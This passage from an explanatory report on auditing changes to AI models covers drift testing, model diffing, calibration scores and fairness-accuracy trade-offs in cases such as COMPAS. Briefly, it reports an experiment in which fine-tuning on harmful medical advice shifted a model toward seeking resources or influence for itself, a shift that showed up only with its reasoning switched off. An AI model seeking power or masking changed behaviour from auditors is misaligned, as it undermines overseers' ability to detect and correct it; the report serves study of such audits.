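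The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it when they combined results from three sets of prompts. With 300 topics, the rate for each falls to about 0.017%, and detecting the same rise from 21% to 30% takes about 985 answers per topic from each version instead of 364, or 591,000 answers in total. An auditor who applies the correction without collecting more answers will miss real changes. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that in other monitoring systems, the correction consistently suppressed false alarms but made the detectors less sensitive.

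An approach that requires fewer answers is to test every topic once, then retest only the flagged topics with fresh answers. On average, fewer than one of 15 false alarms would be flagged again in a second test at the 5% level. However, a real change would have to be detected in both tests, which would happen only 64% of the time if each had 80% power.

Kaplan followed a similar plan after fine-tuning a model on harmful medical advice. A preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour suggested that two had shifted, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two. For one, whether the model sought more resources or influence for itself, the estimated shift shrank from about 18 percentage points to 12, as often happens when researchers select a result because it looked large. The overall score across all seven hadn't moved, so an auditor who relies on a single overall score to avoid the problem of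 many tests can miss a shift in one behaviour.

Repeating a test over time causes the same problem. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year. So when Chauvin and colleagues tracked token probabilities, they reported a change only if the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

### What more access can reveal

Answers and token probabilities can show an auditor that something changed, but the cause usually requires more access.

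| What the auditor has | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | Whether answers changed, on which topics and by how much | What caused the change |
| Token probabilities | Much smaller changes, often at lower cost | What caused the change |
| Weights of both versions | What changed inside the model, and sometimes the subject of the fine-tuning | The developer's reasons, and any change to instructions or filters |
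| Training records | What the developer did, when, and for what stated reason | Whether it had the intended effect |

An auditor who has both sets of weights can run the two versions under identical settings as often as necessary. They can also compare the versions' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens and translated it into words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the passages were unrelated to finance. Adding the difference back into the model as it wrote made it produce text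 resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that differences in token probabilities can also reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do, even on unrelated text.

A real audit would probably be harder. Each of the 33 models in the activation study had learned one narrow subject, and the traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Post-training for a commercial chatbot covers many subjects at once. Some evidence suggests the approach can still work there. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an earlier method that examines only the largest changes in the weights. It revealed what commercial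 fine-tuning had focused on and which topics a model had been trained to forget.

Other researchers look for individual features, which are patterns of activation that match a recognisable concept. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, built a shared dictionary of features for the original and fine-tuned versions of ten test models, and found features that caused the new behaviour. But some apparent differences come from the dictionary itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that appeared in an artificial model with known features when the dictionary had little spare capacity, and disappeared when it had plenty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also lists attributing a feature to fine-tuning as a challenge.

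A model's activations can still show changes that don't appear in its answers. In one of Kaplan's experiments, three quarters of the medical advice used to fine-tune a model was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it did about as well on the questions about self-interest as a version trained only on correct advice. But its activations had shifted, and with the reasoning switched off, its share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. An auditor who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change.

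A model's weights don't show why a developer changed it, but training records might if they include the examples the developer chose, the instructions to the people who rated answers, and copies of the model saved before and after each step. Outsiders rarely see such records, and public documents are a poor substitute. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine major developers publish changelogs, but that these cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. None of the nine lets an outsider verify that the model now in use is the one described in its published safety tests, and six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Such verification is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each version of a model with a code computed from its contents, so an auditor can check later that the version is unchanged.

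### A change can be an improvement

None of these methods shows whether a model's outputs got better or worse. Judging that still requires a target to compare them with. Model Equality Testing doesn't even give the direction of the change, because swapping the old and new samples in the formula leaves the distance the same.

Gao and colleagues also compared pairs of endpoints on programming problems that a computer could mark. The distance between two endpoints was moderately correlated with the gap in their accuracy (R² = 0.39), but some pairs were far apart because they failed in different ways, with one endpoint writing incorrect code and the other producing nonsense.

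Counting a particular kind of answer shows the direction of a change, such as whether mentions of nuclear power rise or fall. The auditor can then read the answers behind the count. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, takes this approach to updates. It measures how often two versions handle a request differently, for example when one answers it and the other passes it to a human, and treats those requests as cases to inspect, not as failures. In the nuclear power example, an auditor would have to read both versions' answers and check their claims against evidence about energy.

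## What can calibration metrics show about a change?

An auditor can most easily compare a model with a target when the outputs are probabilities and the target is a record of what happened, because statisticians have long had ways to score probabilities against outcomes. These scores can show whether an edit to a model like the college's brought its predictions closer to the records. They are also easy to misread, and the most popular one can improve while the predictions get worse.

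### Calibration and its usual measure

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the students it gives a 70% chance of passing, about 70% pass. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so one student who had a 70% chance and failed is no evidence against the model.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An auditor sorts the predictions into bins, for example ten bins that are each ten percentage points wide, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases that came true:

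ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |fₖ − oₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in bin k, N is the total number, fₖ is the average prediction in the bin and oₖ is the observed share. An ECE of 0.10 means the predictions miss by ten percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low, so researchers usually plot the bins as well.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose a model gives 100 students a 61% chance of passing and 69 of them pass, and gives another 100 students a 69% chance and 61 of them pass. With bins ten points wide, all 200 predictions fall into the same bin, and the ECE is zero because the average prediction is 65% and 65% of the students pass. With bins five points wide, each group has its own bin and the ECE is 0.08. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out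 that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

The ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, because it counts chance gaps between predicted and observed rates as error, whether the predictions were too high or too low. If a bin holds 25 predictions of 50%, even a perfectly calibrated model will be off by about eight percentage points on average. An auditor who scores the old version on 10,000 cases and the new one on 200 could therefore wrongly conclude that calibration got worse.

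### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, with a pass counting as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The calculation doesn't require bins. In the college example, the model gave every student in group B a 20% chance, and 30% of them passed according to the records. The squared difference is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for each pass and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 for each failure, so the score is 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.22.

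The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A lower score is again better. Language models minimise this quantity, one token at a time, in their first round of training.

| Prediction for group B | Brier score | Log score | Average plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (before any edit) | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 30% (first edit) | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
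| 50% (second edit) | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Raising the prediction to 30% improves both the Brier score and the log score, while raising it to 50% makes both worse than they were at the start. If the records are right, the first edit is a correction and the second is a distortion.

The last column uses the distance between probability and outcome without squaring it, which changes the result. By that measure, the original 20% scores better than 30%, and a prediction of 0% would score best, at 0.30. An auditor who used this measure would call the first edit a distortion.

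The Brier and log scores avoid this because they are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is p and the model states q, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't affect the last term, and the first is smallest when q = p. Under a proper rule, nobody gains by exaggerating or hedging. Counting right and wrong predictions doesn't have this property. If the college treats any chance below 50% as a prediction of failure, it is right for 70% of group B whether the model gives them 20% or 30%, so the first edit would not change the count.

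The differences in the table look small because most of each score is unavoidable. Without a way to tell the students in group B apart, no prediction can score below 0.21, so only 0.01 of the original 0.22 was the model's error. An auditor would need the results of about 660 students in group B to show reliably that predicting 30% scores better than predicting 20%, by the rule of 2.8 standard errors that Kaplan uses for detecting changes in answers.

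The two proper scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a model assigns 95% probability to a false claim, the penalty is 0.90 under the Brier score and 3.0 under the log score. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty rises only to 1.0, while the log penalty more than doubles to 6.9. The log score is therefore more useful to an auditor who worries that an update has made a model dangerously sure of a few falsehoods.

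### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score can worsen because the probabilities no longer match the frequencies, or because the model no longer distinguishes between cases that really differ. A standard decomposition separates the two:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

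Here k runs over the model's different predictions, and ō is the share of all cases in which the predicted event happened. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how well the model sorts cases into sets with different outcomes, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. If it changes between two audits, the cases have changed, and that alone may explain a difference in the Brier score.

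Suppose the college has equally many students in groups A and B, so that 40% pass overall. The table shows scores for the two edits and for a third, which gives every student the overall rate of 40%.

| Predictions for A and B | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% (before) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| 50% and 30% (first edit) | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
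| 50% and 50% (second edit) | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 40% and 40% (third edit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The first edit removes the miscalibration and leaves the resolution unchanged. The second makes the predictions too high on average and erases a real difference between the groups.

The third edit lowers the ECE from 0.05 to zero, and a company could truthfully advertise that. But the Brier score gets worse, because the model no longer uses information that it had. Debiasing often works by preventing a model from using some information, so an auditor who relies on the ECE alone can mistake a loss of information for a repair.

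### Calibration within groups

In the third edit, the model is calibrated for the college as a whole, but its predictions are 10 points too low for group A and 10 points too high for group B. Checking calibration in each group separately catches this, but similar errors can still cancel out within a group.

Suppose a quarter of group B took a preparatory class, and 60% of those students pass, compared with 20% of the rest. The average is still 30%. A model that gives everyone in group B a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated for the group, but if the college admits only students with at least a 50% chance, it rejects everyone in B, including the students who took the class. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) makes this objection to group calibration. It describes a lender that focuses on studying other customers and assigns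 the same low probability of repayment to everyone in a poor community, including the people who would repay.

A lender can also do this on purpose. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that wants to refuse black applicants. In the example, black applicants tend to live in zip codes with high default rates, but within each zip code black and white applicants default equally often. The bank scores people by zip code and ignores everything else it knows, such as income. Black and white applicants with the same score then default at the same rate, so the scores pass the calibration test while the bank rejects nearly all black applicants, including creditworthy ones. In terms of the decomposition, the bank has given up resolution, and a comparison with a model that used the missing information would reveal the loss.

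Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, multicalibration. Predictions must be calibrated, within a small tolerance, on every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. The collection might contain every group defined by combining four facts about a person, such as "women under 25 in group B who took the preparatory class". It can't contain every possible set of people, because that would require perfect prediction. An auditor who searches the results afterwards for people who did better than predicted will also find some by chance. The rule therefore covers only groups that a developer could have identified from the data beforehand.

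To reach multicalibration, a developer finds a group and a score at which the predictions are off by more than the tolerance, shifts those predictions, and repeats. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that treating an existing model this way need not make it less accurate, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities. This kind of debiasing is therefore a correction almost by design, but only relative to the data, because the method treats the recorded outcomes as correct.

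Checking calibration within groups can also reveal edits that were meant to remove bias but distort the scores instead. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, ignores gender. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Removing gender, which can look like debiasing, overstates the risk that women pose here, and a developer who put it back would be making a correction.

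*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that unequal calibration amounts to discrimination only where it leaves one group worse off, which depends on how people use the scores. That seems right about fairness, but a score that corresponds to different probabilities for men and women still misleads people who read it as a single probability, whether or not it harms anyone.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

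Public arguments about biased predictions more often concern error rates than calibration. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had labelled black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for black and white defendants, and both claims were correct.

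Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. The argument uses four quantities. The base rate p is the share of a group with the outcome, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those people whom the model flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. By definition,

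PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

The college from the earlier example now uses a better model, one that predicts whether each individual student will pass. Each group in the table has 1,000 students.

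| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who pass | 500 | 300 |
| Passing students whom the model predicted to pass | 300 | 180 |
| Failing students whom the model predicted to pass | 100 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

The model correctly predicts a pass for the same share of passing students in both groups, and its predictions of a pass are correct equally often. Yet a failing student in A is more than twice as likely as one in B to be wrongly predicted to pass. The developer could equalise the false positive rates by predicting that 80 more failing students in B will pass, but a predicted pass would then be correct 75% of the time in A and only 56% of the time in B.

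In Chouldechova's 2016 version of the paper, COMPAS had false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white ones, with base rates of 51% and 39%. The formula makes some gap unavoidable, but not one this large. If the tool had also flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate, rather than about twice. The rest of the gap arises mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

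Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities, with no cut-off between high and low risk. They ask for calibration within each group. They also ask that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have it do too. Call these two averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

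p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which gives p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x

If this has to hold for two different values of p with the same x and y, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model must predict perfectly. The other exception is when the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of these two exceptions.

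Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use weather forecasts to show that unequal errors need not be anyone's fault. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, as forecast. The mayor of A can still complain that on sunny days the forecaster gave A a much higher chance of rain than B, even though nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

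A worse score on one fairness metric therefore does not prove distortion. A model that predicted failure for every student would have a false positive rate of zero in both groups. Replacing it with the model in the table opens a gap of 11 percentage points between the two rates, but it also raises the share of correct predictions from 50% to 70% in group A and from 70% to 82% in group B.

A better score doesn't prove that a change was a correction either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues deliberately made risk estimates for black defendants in Broward County less informative by averaging together people with high and low risk. This equalised the false positive rates for black and white defendants, but the share of cases in which the estimates ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender fell from 76% to 57% (chance is 50%). *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017)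 shows that this is close to a general rule. A developer can keep calibration and equalise one kind of error, but the result is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions.

### What counts as a language model's confidence?

For a chatbot, the event to predict is usually that its own answer is correct. An auditor marks each answer right or wrong and compares the marks with the model's confidence. The source of that confidence is less obvious.

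For single-letter answers on a multiple-choice test, the auditor can measure confidence using the probability the model gives that letter. For longer answers, the model can state its confidence as a percentage, or the auditor can look for hedging and refusals. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress, these signals can disagree, and users see only the text. A model might give the right city a token probability of 60% but write that it is 95% sure.

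How often a model generates an answer is different from the probability it assigns to that answer being true. If 30% of a chatbot's stories about carpenters have a woman in the leading role, the chatbot hasn't assigned a 30% probability to any claim, so calibration doesn't apply to the stories. An auditor can only compare the share with a target share.

For questions that have one correct answer, though, researchers can use how often a model gives an answer as a measure of its confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. If 35 of the 50 answers were Paris, the model's confidence in that answer was 70%. This works only at a temperature of 1, because lower temperatures make a model look more confident than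 its own probabilities indicate.

### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that the model was less well calibrated after learning from human ratings than before. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss of calibration as a universal problem across models and training methods.

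Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and post-trained versions of six openly available models, using the same plain prompt and multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The size of the effect varied a lot.

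| Model | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 0.057 → 0.080 | 0.123 → 0.141 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 0.043 → 0.240 | 0.171 → 0.239 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 0.062 → 0.384 | 0.197 → 0.381 |

The post-trained models gave more correct answers but had worse Brier scores. Post-training was therefore a correction if the target is the correct answer, and a distortion (a large one for Gemma) if the target is a probability that a user can rely on.

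Post-training can also reduce accuracy. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of models on 22,267 factual questions that required a name or short phrase instead of a letter. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in every pair. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262, and the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 38 to 596. Across the five pairs, such errors became 10 to 35 times as common.

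Some of the increase in confident errors after post-training comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, the number of confident errors fell by between 47% and 83%. It was still 4 to 14 times as high as in the base models. They attribute most of the increase to the training itself, but in two of the three models the chat format accounted for more than half of it.

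Their measure of confidence, an average of the token probabilities, is also imperfect because it rises when a model settles on one phrasing of an answer, even if its certainty about the fact hasn't changed. But when they asked the post-trained models the same questions ten more times, 68.4% of the confident errors came back with the same false name, which is hard to explain by phrasing alone.

Nakkiran and colleagues avoid the phrasing problem by grouping answers by meaning, and they found the same pattern in more than 650 experiments. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while post-trained ones were often overconfident. They explain this by noting that base models are trained to minimise the log score, which is a proper scoring rule. If a base model were 70% confident on questions it got right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would improve its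 score, and training should already have made such a simple correction. Training on human preferences doesn't reward calibrated probabilities in this way. Xiao and colleagues add that if, say, 70% of raters prefer one answer, this training tends to make the model favour it more than 70% of the time.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B supports the explanation. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with the log score, were better calibrated than a version that was then trained on preferences. But miscalibration can also arise without post-training. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but appeared in too few of the 50 samples.

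An auditor comparing two versions therefore has to question both in the same way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user offers the same answer, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the confidence measure. Wording also matters, since *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrase than its base model.

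None of these studies isolates the effect of debiasing. They compare a base model with one that has gone through post-training of many kinds, most of it meant to make the model helpful. Ordinary post-training can be expected to worsen calibration, so if a company's chatbot is less well calibrated than its base model, that is little evidence that an attempt to reduce bias was the cause.

### Can a developer restore lost calibration?

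The simplest repair is temperature scaling. The developer uses questions with known answers to find the temperature at which the model's confidence best matches its accuracy, then keeps that setting. This leaves the model's top answer unchanged. Xiao and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of one version of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.195 to 0.113. Further fine-tuning on questions with known answers reduced the ECE to 0.024 and raised accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%. Across four models, the same fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07.

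Developers can adjust a model's confidence without known answers if they have a base model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used Google's Gemma 3 12B base model to adjust the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

Prevention has worked less well. Huang and colleagues changed preference training to limit how far it can push one answer above another when the model is uncertain. This cut confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with the standard method, which is useful but small relative to a tenfold increase.

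A model can still be worse after its ECE is restored. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model for calibration alone, it drifted towards random guessing, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25% on questions with four options. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives a less extreme case. Rescaling a model's confidence on 790 questions cut the ECE from 0.182 to 0.021, but the Brier score only fell from 0.285 to 0.247, and a model that gave 50% confidence every time would score 0.25. The rescaled confidence matched accuracy closely on average but gave users almost no information about which answers to trust.

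Companies generally don't publish these two numbers, though they could for most of the tests they already run, since each number requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong mark for every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results from dozens of tests but no calibration figures. Outsiders who want to measure calibration themselves often can't see token probabilities, so they have to prompt the models to state their confidence, or ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears.

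## Does reducing bias cost accuracy?

People who oppose debiasing often assume that it must make a model less accurate, and a short argument seems to prove them right. Suppose a developer considers every available rule for predicting who will pass a course and picks the one with the fewest errors. Another developer does the same but may only consider rules that meet some standard of fairness between two groups. Every rule open to the second developer was also open to the first, so

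lowest error among the fair rules ≥ lowest error among all rules

In the same way, the cheapest flight before noon can't cost less than the cheapest flight of the day.

The argument is valid, but it compares the best possible rule with the best possible fair rule, and few models in use are as good as either. A change that makes a poor model fairer can also make it more accurate. The argument also assumes that both developers score their rules on the same people and against the same correct records.

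### The frontier of accuracy and fairness

The best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness form a frontier. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) define it in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* by comparing rules on the error in each group and the gap between the groups. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule is at least as good on all of these and better on one.

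The college example shows what a frontier looks like. Suppose each group has 600 students, and the college knows only whether each student is strong or weak. 80% of strong students pass, as do 20% of weak ones. Group A has 300 strong students and group B has 100, so the pass rates are still 50% and 30%. The most accurate rule predicts that strong students will pass and weak ones will fail, and it is right 80% of the time. It predicts a pass for 50% of group A but only 17% of group B.

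To make those shares equal, the college has to change its prediction for 200 students, for example by predicting that 200 strong students in A will fail. Each changed prediction has a 20% chance of being right instead of 80%, so accuracy falls to 70%. Between these two rules, closing the gap by one percentage point lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. Plotting accuracy against the gap therefore gives a straight line, which is the frontier for this criterion; other criteria have different frontiers.

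| Most accurate rule that… | With the information the college has | If the college could foresee every result |
|---|---|---|
| meets no fairness requirement | 80% | 100% |
| predicts a pass for equal shares of A and B | 70% | 90% |
| has equal true positive rates in A and B | 73% | 100% |

Requiring equal shares would lower even a perfect model's accuracy, because the groups' base rates differ. Requiring equal true positive rates would not lower it, since a perfect model already finds every passing student in both groups. If A and B had the same mix of strong and weak students, every figure in the middle column would be 80%.

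With the college's actual information, the way to equalise true positive rates with the least loss of accuracy is to predict failure for 133 strong students in A, which does not help students in B. *Algorithm Design* (2021) examines the frontier's shape when fairness means similar error rates. If each group has a lower error rate than the other under the rule that suits it best, the frontier runs between those two rules. Otherwise, it can also include rules that make predictions worse for both groups to bring their error rates closer together.

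The best rule under a fairness requirement often just uses a different cut-off for each group. For equal shares, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give a formula that, with A as the group predicted to pass more often, becomes

cut-off for A = ½ + λ / (2π_A)

cut-off for B = ½ − λ / (2π_B)

where π is each group's share of all the people, and λ is the price of fairness: how many points of accuracy the developer will give up to close the gap by one point. In the example, each group is half the total, so a λ of 0.3 puts the cut-offs at 80% and 20%. Those are the chances of the strong students in A and the weak students in B, whose predictions have to change. A developer unwilling to pay 0.3 wouldn't change any.

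### How large is the cost in practice?

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how reducing bias would affect accuracy in bail decisions, using records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model, without using race, to estimate each defendant's chance of being arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants. The safest rule, which detains everyone above a single level of risk, would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants.

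For each of three fairness requirements, they found the safest rule that met it and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. "Low risk" in the table means the person would have been released under the single cut-off.

| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
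| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These increases are substantial, but they are relative to the crime expected under the safest rule, so a 9% increase doesn't mean nine more crimes per hundred people released. Some increase was also almost inevitable, because every rule used the same risk estimates and was compared with the safest one. The study therefore measures the tradeoff between reducing bias and preventing crime when decisions already make the best use of those estimates. It can't show what would happen in a court whose current decisions fall well short of that.

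Equal base rates wouldn't necessarily remove the trade-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example of two populations with the same average risk, one of which has more people at very high risk. Using a single cut-off still means detaining more people from that population.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, also gave each group its own cut-off, but found almost no loss of accuracy. They studied mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail in Kansas, housing inspections in San José, support for students likely to drop out in El Salvador, and help for teachers' crowdfunding appeals. Each programme had a fixed number of places, so they measured accuracy as the share of those selected who turned out to have the predicted outcome. Their fairness measure was each group's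 true positive rate, which is the share of the group's cases with that outcome that the programme reached.

Before the adjustment, the jail programme's true positive rate was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in the dropout programme was as large as 250%. The researchers set the cut-offs using one period's data and tested them on a later period. The disparities shrank substantially, while accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. For the jail programme, which had 500 places, one point is five people. None of the accuracy changes was statistically significant. That alone would be weak evidence that the adjustment didn't reduce accuracy, but the estimated changes were also small.

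It isn't clear why the two studies differ so much. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when a programme selects only the highest-scoring people, those just below the cut-off are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it, so swapping them barely reduces accuracy. A rule that detains 30% of defendants has to reach much further down the list. This explanation is plausible, but Rodolfa and colleagues also varied the number of places in the jail programme and found almost no loss of accuracy at any size they tried. The choice of criterion may also matter, since in the college example equal true positive rates reduced accuracy less than equal shares did.

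### Why accuracy and fairness can improve together

If a model falls short of the fairness-accuracy frontier, a developer can make it both fairer and more accurate. Models often fall short because they predict the wrong thing. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) examines a commercial algorithm that a hospital used to enrol the highest-scoring 3% of patients in a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' health costs instead of their health needs.

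The researchers had records for 48,784 patients. They trained a replacement on half of them to predict how many chronic illnesses each patient would have the following year, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with seven random splits. On average, the black patients whom the hospital's algorithm enrolled had 6.5 chronic illnesses and the white patients 5.1. With the replacement, the figures were 7.6 and 7.4, so the programme reached sicker patients in both groups and the gap between them almost disappeared. The researchers concluded with statistical confidence that the gap could be cut by 64% without any loss of accuracy. But when they judged accuracy by patients' costs, they could no longer establish that the algorithm could be improved, so whether a model falls short of the frontier depends on the target used to measure accuracy.

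Poor information about the cases can also make a model both inaccurate and biased. American counties tax homes on their estimated value, and often know little about a home beyond its size and age. Suppose one home is worth $100,000 and another $300,000, and a model with no useful information values both at $200,000. The owner of the cheaper home then pays twice the proper tax, and the other owner pays two-thirds of theirs. Better information would correct both errors and make the tax fairer.

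Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, tested this with 26 million sales from 95% of US counties. They counted a valuation as accurate if it was close to the sale price, and as fair if owners of cheap homes did not pay a higher share of their home's value than owners of expensive ones. For each of 2,059 counties, they built one model with three facts about each home and another with every fact available. Using every fact significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. They also added neighbourhood data from the census to the official valuations in 1,619 counties, which significantly changed both measures in 238 counties and improved both in 229 of those.

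This is strong evidence that better information can improve both accuracy and fairness, but it doesn't show that a fairness requirement can be imposed without reducing accuracy. The researchers added data to improve the valuations and then checked whether fairness improved too, rather than imposing a fairness requirement and measuring the loss in accuracy. In most counties, at least one of the two changes was too small to be significant. And by their definition of fairness, a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly fair, which is not true if fairness means equal shares and base rates differ.

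Smith and colleagues note that appeals can make property tax valuations more accurate but less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for the owners of expensive homes.

A model can also fall short because it has too little data about one group. Rodolfa and colleagues tried choosing the best model for each ethnic group separately. For Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the jail data, this reduced the disparity less reliably than using one model for everyone. They suspect that, with such a small group, the model that looked best often did so by chance. When they resampled the data so that more than 20% of the people were Hispanic, the separate models did about as well as the single one. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy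 Frontier* (2025) studies the general problem, including how a developer with a limited budget should divide data collection between groups.

### Equally accurate models and less discriminatory alternatives

Developers can also reduce disparities by choosing among models that are about equally accurate. Training involves random choices, such as which records to train on and in what order, so two runs of the same procedure can produce models that are equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

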